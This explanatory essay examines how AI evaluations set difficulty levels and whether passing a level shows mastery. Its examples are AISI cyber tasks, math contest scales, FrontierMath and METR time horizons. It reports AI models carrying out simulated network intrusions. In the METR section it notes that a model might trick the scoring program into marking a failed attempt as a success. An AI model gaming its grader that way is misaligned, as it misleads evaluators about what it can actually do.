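# Graded problem sets in AI evaluation: how difficulty levels are set and whether passing a level shows mastery

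## Graded problem sets and the meaning of mastery

A graded problem set is a collection of test problems sorted into difficulty levels. Many AI evaluations use one. The testers give the levels names such as "apprentice" and "expert", run an AI system on the problems and report how often it succeeds at each level. Readers then tend to treat the result like a person's exam grade, as a sign that the system has or lacks that level of skill.

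*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes tests that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, ran on an Anthropic model. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI did not conclude that the model has the skill of an expert attacker, because even expert-level challenges test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

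AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run. This is much stronger evidence of attacking skill, but it came from a different kind of test, so it doesn't change what could be concluded in April from the 73% on its own.

### Terms

A *problem* is one task in a test (psychologists call it an "item"), which a system either solves or doesn't. A *level* is a group of problems meant to be similarly difficult, ranked among other levels. *Difficulty* is how unlikely a particular test-taker is to solve a problem, so the same problem can differ in difficulty between test-takers. For example, 47 + 25 is hard for a six-year-old but trivial for a calculator. A *pass mark* is the lowest score that counts as passing a level. AISI reported success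 rates without a pass mark, so readers who conclude that Mythos Preview "passed" the expert level are using a pass mark of their own.

*Performance* is the score a system gets on particular problems under particular conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists some of those conditions: the settings, the tools the system may use, and the computing budget. AISI's 73% is an average over five runs, each with a budget of up to 50 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). *Ability* is an estimated property of the system itself, placed on the same scale as difficulty. Testers use it to predict performance on other problems.

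*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about the skill it is meant to measure. Disputes about it are hard to settle with more scores. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) on tasks in invented languages. The models struggled, although one of them, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, had scored 87.6% on a standard test of school mathematics and 77.3% on one of academic knowledge. The tasks may require an ability other than reasoning, but the paper rejects that explanation. It argues that abstracting from meaning is part of much of what people call reasoning. Someone who defines reasoning more narrowly can accept all the paper's scores and still disagree with that argument.

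### Ranking test-takers and describing what they can do

Testers can interpret a score in two ways. A *norm-referenced* interpretation compares the test-taker with others who took the same test, as an IQ score does. A *criterion-referenced* interpretation describes what the test-taker can do, as a driving test does, and everyone could pass or everyone could fail. According to the measurement specialist W. James Popham in New Learning Online's *Popham on the Types of Test*, the basic difference is how educators interpret the scores, so one test can serve both purposes.

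AISI has used its tasks in both ways. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models that anyone can download with models that their developers keep private. The downloadable GLM-5.2 did about as well as private models released four months earlier. That result is norm-referenced, and the ranking on those 70 tasks holds whether or not they cover the field well. A claim such as "This model can do expert work" is criterion-referenced and needs far more evidence. The two purposes also call for different problems. A problem that everybody solves is useless for ranking, but it must stay in a test of what people can do if it belongs to the skill.

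The psychologist Robert Glaser introduced criterion-referenced measurement in 1963. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), from ASCD, an American association of educators, attributes the method's failure to fulfil its promise to several confusions. The "criterion" is the domain of skill that the test samples, but a common confusion is to take it to be the pass mark. If a school wants pupils to be able to add any two single-digit numbers, that ability is the criterion. The rule that they must get 80% of the questions right is a pass mark, which the school could change without changing the skill being tested. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, traced the confusion to two ideas in the early writing, absolute standards and detailed specifications of content, which later authors stressed to different degrees.

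In graded AI tests, a clear description of the problem domain matters more than a pass mark. It lets a tester report that a system solves about 85% of the problems in the domain, even without a pass mark. Readers can't generalise from a pass if they don't know what domain the problems came from. Carro and colleagues warn that practitioners in AI evaluation make a similar mistake when they confuse the quality they care about with the metric they use for it, because they can then no longer ask whether the metric is any good.

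### Three parts of mastery

A model has mastered a skill at a given difficulty level if it can reliably solve the full range of problems the skill covers at that level, including unfamiliar ones. A tester can separately check reliability on problems at that level, coverage of the full range, and transfer to unfamiliar kinds of problems.

Whole-number addition is a good example because the rule is well known, a machine can check every answer, and the number of digits can be used to set difficulty levels. There are also too many possible problems to memorise. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) drew its problems from numbers below 2^64, which form about 3 × 10^38 pairs. It tested twelve then-current LLMs, which scored between 73.8% and 99.8% on ordinary sums.

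The models also had some odd lapses in reliability that those scores didn't show. A person who can work out 1364 + 2638 can also work out 2638 + 1364. In an example from the study, a model correctly answered 4002 for one order but dropped a carry and answered 3902 for the other. Some models were right in one order and wrong in the other on up to 20% of pairs. Small slips also compound in longer sums. A system that gets each column right 99% of the time will get a five-digit sum right about 95% of the time (0.99^5) and a twenty-digit sum right about 82% of the time (0.99^20).

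Gaps in coverage are harder to see, because a good average can hide them. An LLM writes its answer from left to right, while carries travel from right to left, so the first digit depends on carries the model has not yet worked out. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that two small models behaved as though they looked one column ahead and no further. For 147 + 293 that is enough: the middle digits make 13, so a carry comes whatever the units do. For 147 + 255 the middle digits make 9, the carry depends on the units, and the shortcut comes down to a coin toss. Two digits have nineteen possible sums, from 0 to 18, and only a sum of 9 forces a guess. Expected accuracy on the first digit is therefore

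(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%.

This calculation treats the nineteen possible sums as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 occurs one time in ten, and the figure drops to 95%. The two models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%, and they did poorly on exactly the problems where the middle digits added up to 9. With four numbers to add, nine of the 37 possible column sums force a guess, and treating the sums as equally likely again gives about 88%.

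To test transfer, Yan and colleagues replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols and supplied the key, leaving the arithmetic unchanged. Accuracy fell to about 7.5% or less, even for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored 99.8% on ordinary digits. People who knew the method would also slow down and make more mistakes, but hardly on that scale. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) used words as symbols, so that the coded sum read as a sentence. In one prompt, the code for 34825 + 6071 began with "what is the capital of France". OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, sometimes replied to the sentence, while the simpler GPT-4o consistently identified the task as addition. This is a failure to recognize that the task is addition, which testers should distinguish from an inability to add.

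All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the results are no guide to how well current ones add. They do show that the parts of mastery come apart in systems with high scores. Three imaginary adders make the separation complete:

- One is a table of all two-digit sums that need no carry. It is never wrong on those, has no entry for 47 + 25, and is useless if the digits become letters. It has reliability alone.
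- Another gets every kind of two-digit sum right nine times in ten, no kind more often than that, and is lost without ordinary digits. It has coverage alone.
- A third works equally well in digits, letters or any other notation, but it never carries, and it slips on one in ten of the sums that need no carry. It has transfer alone.

If all three take a test of 100 two-digit sums in ordinary digits, 90 of which need no carry, their average scores are 90, 90 and 81. With a pass mark of 80%, all three pass.

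### Five premises between a pass and mastery

To get from "the system passed this level" to "the system has mastered this skill at this level", a reader has to accept five premises:

1. The problems represent the skill.
2. The levels order difficulty correctly for this system.
3. The score is high enough, and certain enough, for the claim.
4. Familiarity with the problems does not explain the score.
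5. The success carries over outside the test.

The conclusion depends on all five being true. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 59% chance that all five were.

How well a problem set represents a skill depends partly on its proportions. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), a paper on checking the rubrics that graders use, takes two demands from validity theory: each element must be relevant to the domain, and the set as a whole must cover the domain in the right proportions. Its method sorts every criterion in a rubric into one of five classes, from core to irrelevant, and computes the share in each. A tester could do the same for the problems in a set. Even large tests can be badly unbalanced. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific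 Tests instead* that MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. A plain average over all its questions therefore gives law nearly six times the weight of chemistry, though nobody has argued that law is the better sign of general intelligence.

The order of the levels matters because people assume that a system that passes a high level can also pass the levels below it. Longer sums are never easier for a system that applies one method column by column. But Yan and colleagues found that many models got worse at four to six digits and then better again at eight to ten. For such a model, "ten digits" is not a higher level than "five digits", and passing at ten doesn't show that it can do five. AISI bases its cyber levels on years of human experience, with ten or more for "expert", and whether that order holds for an AI system has to be tested.

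AISI's 73% is an average success rate. The model might solve every expert task about three times in four, or it might solve nearly three quarters of the tasks every time and the rest never, which would suggest a gap in the range of tasks it can do. The 70-task version of the suite that AISI used in July also has only eight expert tasks, so solving one more or one fewer changes the score by 12.5 percentage points.

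If an exam repeats questions that students have already seen, a good result is equally consistent with memorising and learning. Any published AI test may have this problem, because test problems do end up in training data. The usual remedy is to ask new questions, and *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) does this with LLMs. It replicated a study of how people judge rule-breaking (for example, when a restaurant bans dogs to keep out noisy pets), using new stories that were not online until after the models' training had ended. If models respond to the new stories as they do to the old ones, rote memory alone cannot explain their responses. A model that memorises at first may also learn later. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment on modular addition, the clock-face kind in which 9 + 5 makes 2. The model first memorised answers, then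 acquired a general procedure, then lost the memorised part. A test made up of its practice problems could not have distinguished the early stage from the late one.

Whether passing a test predicts success outside it depends on what the test leaves out. AISI's simulated company network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Failures also need careful interpretation. In a second simulation, of an industrial control system, the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and did not finish, so AISI concluded little about its skill with industrial equipment.

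### Why a pass means more for a person

A teacher whose pupil passes an addition test seldom checks whether the test measures mastery, and usually does not need to, because much of that checking was done earlier on other people. Roschelle's *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams* explains that exam makers try out candidate problems on a sample of students, use item response theory (statistical models that jointly estimate problem difficulty and test-taker ability) to keep the problems that separate strong students from weak ones, and compare results on the new test with other measures of performance. This evidence all comes from humans, so it does not guarantee that the problems separate strong AI systems from weak ones. Roschelle also argues that LLMs, which he describes as working from word frequencies, are far from the structured knowledge of an expert. That argument is now much less convincing,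 but the point about calibration does not depend on it.

Sühr and colleagues give the condition a formal statement. Let X be the score and ξ the underlying ability. A test is *measurement invariant* for a group g if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for every y,

where F is the distribution of scores. In words: test-takers of equal ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. Without that, 73% from an LLM and 73% from a person need not indicate the same ability. Their main examples are tests of personality and intelligence, where one may doubt that the trait exists in a model at all. Addition and hacking are easier cases, since a correct sum is correct whoever produces it. What may not carry over is the step from those correct answers to the rest of the skill.

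A few good questions can show whether a person understands a concept because people tend to misunderstand it in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. Anyone with a human misunderstanding of the concept gets at least one of them wrong. This guarantee extends to LLMs if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. To test this, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time on each of two tasks, producing an example of it and editing one.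 When judging whether a given example fitted the concept, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half for guessing. The study assumes by definition that a person who passes the keystone can use the concept, though teachers may doubt that a good definition proves this. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025. Even so, an exam designed to catch human misunderstandings can't be relied on to catch other kinds.

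When a child adds five-digit numbers correctly, the only plausible explanation is that the child applied the rule, because no child has memorised enough sums. An LLM, however, has trained on a large share of all published text, including worked solutions. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* that such models may rely on similar cases from their training instead of applying the rule. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites studies of models' internal workings, some of which found structured, algorithm-like procedures while others found pattern-matching shortcuts. A good result on a test validated for some capacity in humans may therefore not be adequate evidence that an LLM has that capacity, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) states.

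Mancoridis and colleagues note that a system that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample drawn in the same way. The system must not have trained on either sample, but the prediction needs no assumption about how the system resembles a person.

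## Levels assigned by experts

AI testers rely on judgement when they sort problems into named levels, as a teacher does when saving the hard questions for the end of an exam. They write or collect the problems and describe a typical person for each level. Experts in the field then assign each problem to the lowest level whose typical person they think could solve it.

Having experts assign difficulty levels is cheap because nobody has to recruit hundreds of people to sit the test, and readers can understand the results without any statistics. Experts can also rate problems that nobody has solved yet. Before April 2025, every model failed all of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks. A statistical method could not have used those failures to tell the hardest task from the easiest, but an experienced security tester could have made a reasonable guess.

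### Four levels of cyber task

AISI's "narrow" cyber tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). For its July 2026 comparison of downloadable and private models, AISI used 70 tasks from a suite of 96, graded by the experience a person would typically need:

| Level | Typical person | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
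| Technical non-expert | Technical background but little cybersecurity experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Models have progressed through these levels quickly. In late 2023, they succeeded on apprentice tasks less than 9% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). By 2025, the best models averaged 50% on apprentice tasks, and one model had completed an expert task for the first time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview scored 73% at expert level.

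The suite's top level now leaves models little room to improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the suite's longest tasks. Long tasks and expert tasks are not quite the same, but AISI concluded that some of the latest models were at the limit of what the suite could measure. AISI's newest results, from December 2026, come from its harder simulated networks instead.

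Each milestone listed in the December 2025 report marks a first success at a level, which is a much lower standard than passing that level. According to the list, models started to complete expert-level tasks in 2025, "up from apprentice-level" in 2023. But the models failed more than nine in ten apprentice tasks in 2023, and the best of them still failed half in 2025.

Scores at different levels may also come from different conditions. In the April 2026 results, AISI allowed models up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt at the two lower levels and allowed newer models up to 50 million at the two upper levels. A model's expert score therefore can't be compared directly with its apprentice score. When AISI improved one model's tools and instructions, the model's score on a separate set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, so part of an upward trend in scores may come from better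 tools.

### When a label changes its meaning

In December 2025 AISI described apprentice-level tasks as needing less than one year of experience. In July 2026 it put the figure at roughly one to three years. The effect on the trend depends on whether only the wording changed or tasks also moved between levels.

If only the wording changed, past scores remain valid, but readers will interpret them differently. The 50% from 2025 would now mean half of the tasks suited to someone with up to three years in the job, rather than half of the tasks suited to a beginner, which makes the same result sound more impressive.

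If tasks are moved between levels, the scores change even when the models' answers do not. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on 18 non-expert tasks. At apprentice level it succeeds 80% of the time on the ten easiest tasks and 30% of the time on the other fifteen, which averages 50%. The testers then decide that the ten easiest tasks need no real experience and move them down a level. The apprentice average drops to 30%. The non-expert average also drops, from 90% to 86%, because the added tasks are harder than the ones already there. The model seems to have got worse at both levels. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon.

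AISI chose the 70 tasks to compare models over time, so a change of wording is the more likely explanation. But anyone combining the 2025 figures with later ones needs to know which explanation is correct.

Labels can also change meaning when other people repeat them. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a press account of the July analysis, says the four levels run from "nontechnical work" to expert challenges. AISI's lowest level is for people with a technical background, so the article makes the easiest tasks sound much easier than they are.

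Years of experience are only a rough guide to difficulty, even if the definition of each level stays the same. Security work is specialised, and someone with ten years in web security might fail an apprentice task in cryptography. A task may also demand long experience because it needs a long chain of reasoning, or because it depends on an obscure detail that most people in the field meet only once or twice in a career. The obscure detail might be easy and the long reasoning hard for a model trained on most of the published documentation, yet both tasks would be labelled "expert".

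### A scale for contest mathematics

Mathematics contests provide more expert judgements of difficulty, because organisers and coaches have been ranking problems for decades. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a single difficulty scale from three American and international contests for school students. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 problems that get progressively harder, each with a whole-number answer. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) each have six problems that require written proofs.

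The scale joins two sets of ratings. Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares students for contests, rates problems from many competitions from 1 to 10, but only by contest and position, such as "AIME problems 4–6". Evan Chen, a coach of the US team for the IMO, rates each olympiad problem individually on his Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), which runs in steps of five up to 50. Epoch AI used contest position for the AIME and Chen's ratings for the olympiads:

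| Rating | Problems | Best results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AIME 1–3 | Above 95% |
| 3 | AIME 4–6 | Above 95% |
| 4 | AIME 7–10 | Above 95% |
| 5 | AIME 11–13 | Above 95% |
| 6 | AIME 14–15 | 69% |
| 7 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 5–15 | All five problems solved at least once |
| 8 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 20–35 | All four problems solved by some system |
| 9 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 40–50 | Neither of two problems solved |

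The scale leaves out ratings 1 and 10. A 1 is for ordinary school word problems, which none of the contests covers, and a 10 is for problems generally too hard for even very hard contests.

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored the 69% at rating 6. Its failures reflected unreliability more than a lack of skill, since it solved each of the four problems at least once in four attempts. Because there were so few problems, Epoch AI also looked at the harder half of a student-run contest, which has 15 problems at about the same rating, and found a similar score of 78%.

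Epoch AI describes Chen's ratings as highly consistent with the company's. The company's level descriptions, for example, put the easiest third and sixth problems on olympiads at 8 and average ones at 9. But Epoch AI used those descriptions when choosing where to divide Chen's scale, so some of the agreement comes from that choice. The steps between levels also differ in kind. Between 6 and 7, the task changes from finding a number to writing a proof, and a system could be good at one and poor at the other.

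Problems with the same rating can also differ considerably in difficulty. The experimental systems that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO solved both of its problems rated 8. Chen had rated these 20 and 25, at the easy end of the band rated 8. Google's publicly available Deep Think, a somewhat weaker variant of one of those systems, failed a 2024 problem also rated 8 in all ten attempts.

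### What a gap in the range hides

Chen rated the six problems of the 2025 IMO at 5, 15, 15, 20, 25 and 50. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the five easier problems, which was just enough for a gold medal, and failed the one rated 50. If difficulty works the same way for these models as for people, their limit was between 25 and 50. A system that could barely solve a problem rated 25 would have won the same medal as one that could solve anything up to 45.

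Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals AI models won at the 2025 IMO showed little about progress. Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem rated 30 that May, so solving one rated 25 in July was not a new ability. The contest also gave no way to compare the new models with AlphaProof, a specialised Google system that had solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 IMO, because it had no problem near that rating.

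The mix of problems in this contest was bad luck. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but this one had at least five rated 25 or lower, which has happened in only one other contest since 2000. A reader who sees only the words "gold medal" wouldn't know this. The medals did show reliability, since each system had a single submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

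The range of 25 to 50 also depends on Chen's order of difficulty holding for AI models, and there was already some reason to doubt that it does. No publicly available model solved the problem rated 5, the easiest for people, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 when given four attempts.

### The FrontierMath tiers

By 2026, testing the strongest models required harder problems than school contests could supply. FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for testing AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in 2024, models solved less than 2% of the problems.

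GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is equivalent to missing one of the tier's 43 problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported on 12 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, so AI had solved every problem in the tier at least once.

Epoch AI's contest scale includes only 2025 problems and models older than GPT-6 Astra, so Astra is not on it. Astra would very probably rank at or near the top, since it would be strange for a model that solves nearly all of a set of research-level problems from FrontierMath to struggle with most olympiad problems. This is not certain, because FrontierMath asks for answers that a computer can check, whereas olympiads ask for proofs.

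There is another gap above Tier 4, much like the one at the 2025 IMO. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 open problems, for their interest and difficulty, from a list of 652 associated with Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. A model can therefore go from 98% at one level to 3% at the next, and neither score is much evidence of how it would do on problems in between. The low score is partly due to the selection of problems, which excluded any that a person or an AI had solved by August 2026.

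### Checking the experts

Testers can check expert grading by asking two experts to grade the same problems separately. The share of problems on which they agree is a flattering measure, because they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of problems that both experts put at the same level, and p_e is the share expected if each had assigned levels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If both experts used AISI's proportions of 18, 25, 19 and 8 tasks, chance agreement would be

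p_e = (18² + 25² + 19² + 8²) / 70² = 28%.

If two experts agreed on 70% of the tasks and chance alone would produce 28% agreement, their kappa would be (0.70 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.58. They would have disagreed about 21 of the 70 tasks, enough to change a level's average. Versions of kappa that give partial credit for near misses suit ordered levels better, because confusing "apprentice" with "practitioner" is a smaller mistake than confusing "apprentice" with "expert".

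AISI's July analysis gives no figure of this kind. Chen's ratings come from one person, and Epoch AI calls them subjective but as close to an authoritative expert opinion as exists. That may be good enough for ranking olympiad problems, but it is more of a concern when a government relies on the levels to judge a security risk.

Experts can agree and still be wrong, because they can all make or overlook the same mistake. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, yet in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. An update in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

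Errors in an answer key distort difficulty as well as scores. If a third of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect mathematician will score about 67%. Anyone who trusts the key will think the faulty problems are the hardest in the set, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. Experts who rate the problems' difficulty without solving them are unlikely to notice the errors.

### Levels for whole systems

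Some experts assign levels to AI systems directly. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, proposed a ranking for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Above that, the levels depend on how the system compares with skilled adults:

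| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Morris and colleagues grade narrow and general systems separately. In 2023 they classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman at its one task, and ChatGPT as "Emerging" across the whole range of tasks. The "skilled adults" they compare systems with are people who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would compare a system only with people fluent in English.

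The percentiles lack the main advantage of expert grading, although they look more exact than AISI's years of experience. To place a system at the 90th percentile, evaluators have to give the same tasks to a representative sample of skilled adults. *Levels of AGI* does not supply those tasks, and testing a general system would require a great many.

A percentile is also norm-referenced, so a system can rank above experts without a high score. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. A system could outscore the typical specialist on either set and still get more than half the questions wrong. In AISI's cyber suite, by contrast, "expert" describes the task, so solving 73% of the expert tasks does not show that a model outperformed 73% of experts, or any particular share of them.

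The OECD's AI capability indicators (2025) divide human abilities into nine areas, including language, problem-solving and physical manipulation, and describe five levels in each, with the fifth roughly equivalent to human ability. Experts read the evidence about current systems and choose the description that fits best. This is closer to a criterion-referenced scale, and policymakers can understand it without knowing any benchmark.

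Expert rating relies on judgement twice, in writing the level descriptions and in matching systems to them. Matching can be awkward when a system does some of what level 4 describes but fails at part of level 2, because a single number can't show both. The ratings also become outdated quickly. The OECD placed the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every area, before any model had completed one of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks.

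## Levels measured by how long people take

AISI also grades its cyber tasks by how long an expert would need to complete them. Hours are a fixed unit, so this avoids the problem of testers redefining labels such as "apprentice" from one report to the next. METR, a research nonprofit, built the best-known measure of this kind, the *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

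The time people take, rather than the time the model takes, sets a task's difficulty level. The model is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes.

### From human times to a time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests financial trading strategies, without breaking any of its functions.

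METR first pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. But they are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" is one a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR paid extra for speed or success in the original 2025 study, and people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

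The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The geometric mean suits times that differ by multiples, because one very slow person raises it less than they raise the ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

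The AI then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's staff check suspicious successes in case the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms (natural ones, here), doubling a task's length from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as doubling it from ten hours to twenty. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's record of successes and failures most likely, and it gives less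 weight to tasks that are closely related to many others in the suite.

The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve. Since σ(x) is 0.8 when x = log 4, the task length must satisfy β(log h − log t) = log 4, which gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

### What "can do 12-hour tasks" means

Suppose a model has h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. Its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. These numbers are very close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The curve gives these predictions for tasks of other lengths:

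| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

This model "can do 12-hour tasks" in the sense that it succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a person 12 hours, or a day and a half of work. A user would have to cut the task to little more than an hour to bring failures down to one in five. The model may also succeed on mostly the same tasks each time. It can sometimes complete much longer tasks, since the curve predicts success on nearly a third of 48-hour tasks.

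Ranking two models by their 50% horizons alone can give the wrong order for a particular use. A second model with h = 6 hours and β = 1.2 has half the 50% horizon of the first but a longer 80% horizon, at 1.9 hours. The curves cross at three hours, so the second model is the better choice only for tasks shorter than that. Some such crossings are probably noise, though. In a March 2026 analysis of its own methods, METR found that the curves predicted results on unseen tasks slightly better when all models shared one value of β than when each had its own.

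An employer might want 99% reliability. Extending the first model's curve to that level gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Even a few faulty tasks would also keep any model from reaching 99%.

### The case for measuring in hours

METR's main argument for measuring tasks by how long they take people is that it puts very different models on one scale. An ordinary benchmark is useful only while models get some of it right and some of it wrong, and a score on one benchmark can't be compared with a score on another. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of GPT-2, which could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5, which could complete tasks that take around three hours. No single ordinary benchmark would have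 distinguished both GPT-2 and GPT-5 from models close to them in ability.

The scale also helped to explain why the models of early 2025 beat experts on many benchmarks but were not much help with people's everyday work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that the best of them, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could do some tasks that take experts hours but were reliable only on tasks that take experts up to a few minutes. A benchmark of short questions would show that the models were reliable on short tasks, but not that they were less reliable on longer ones.

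People without training in statistics can understand an hour of work, so forecasts in hours are easier to state and check than forecasts of when a model will become an "expert". In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would have a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called such forecasts much too conservative.

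The rate of progress is also better established than any single horizon. If every task took half as long as METR believes, every model's horizon would halve, but the time it takes for horizons to double would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with several treatments of the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, an error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the longest tasks would look too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

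### How uncertain the horizons are

Even skilled people differ greatly in how long they take on the same task. In its March analysis, METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, which METR has to infer from the same timings. Under its model of these errors, combining four successful attempts narrows the factor to about 1.6. Experts' estimates are less accurate than a single timing, with 80% falling within a factor of about four, so a task that an expert puts at 12 hours could easily take 3 hours or 48.

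Most of the long tasks depend on such estimates. The January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Lee calculates that timing one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, and METR would have to find experienced programmers who were free for a month.

Tasks rank among the longest partly because people overestimated their lengths, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. To find out by how much, METR added extra random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no error. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts little weight on the exact figure, because the same amount of added error sometimes made no difference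 and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

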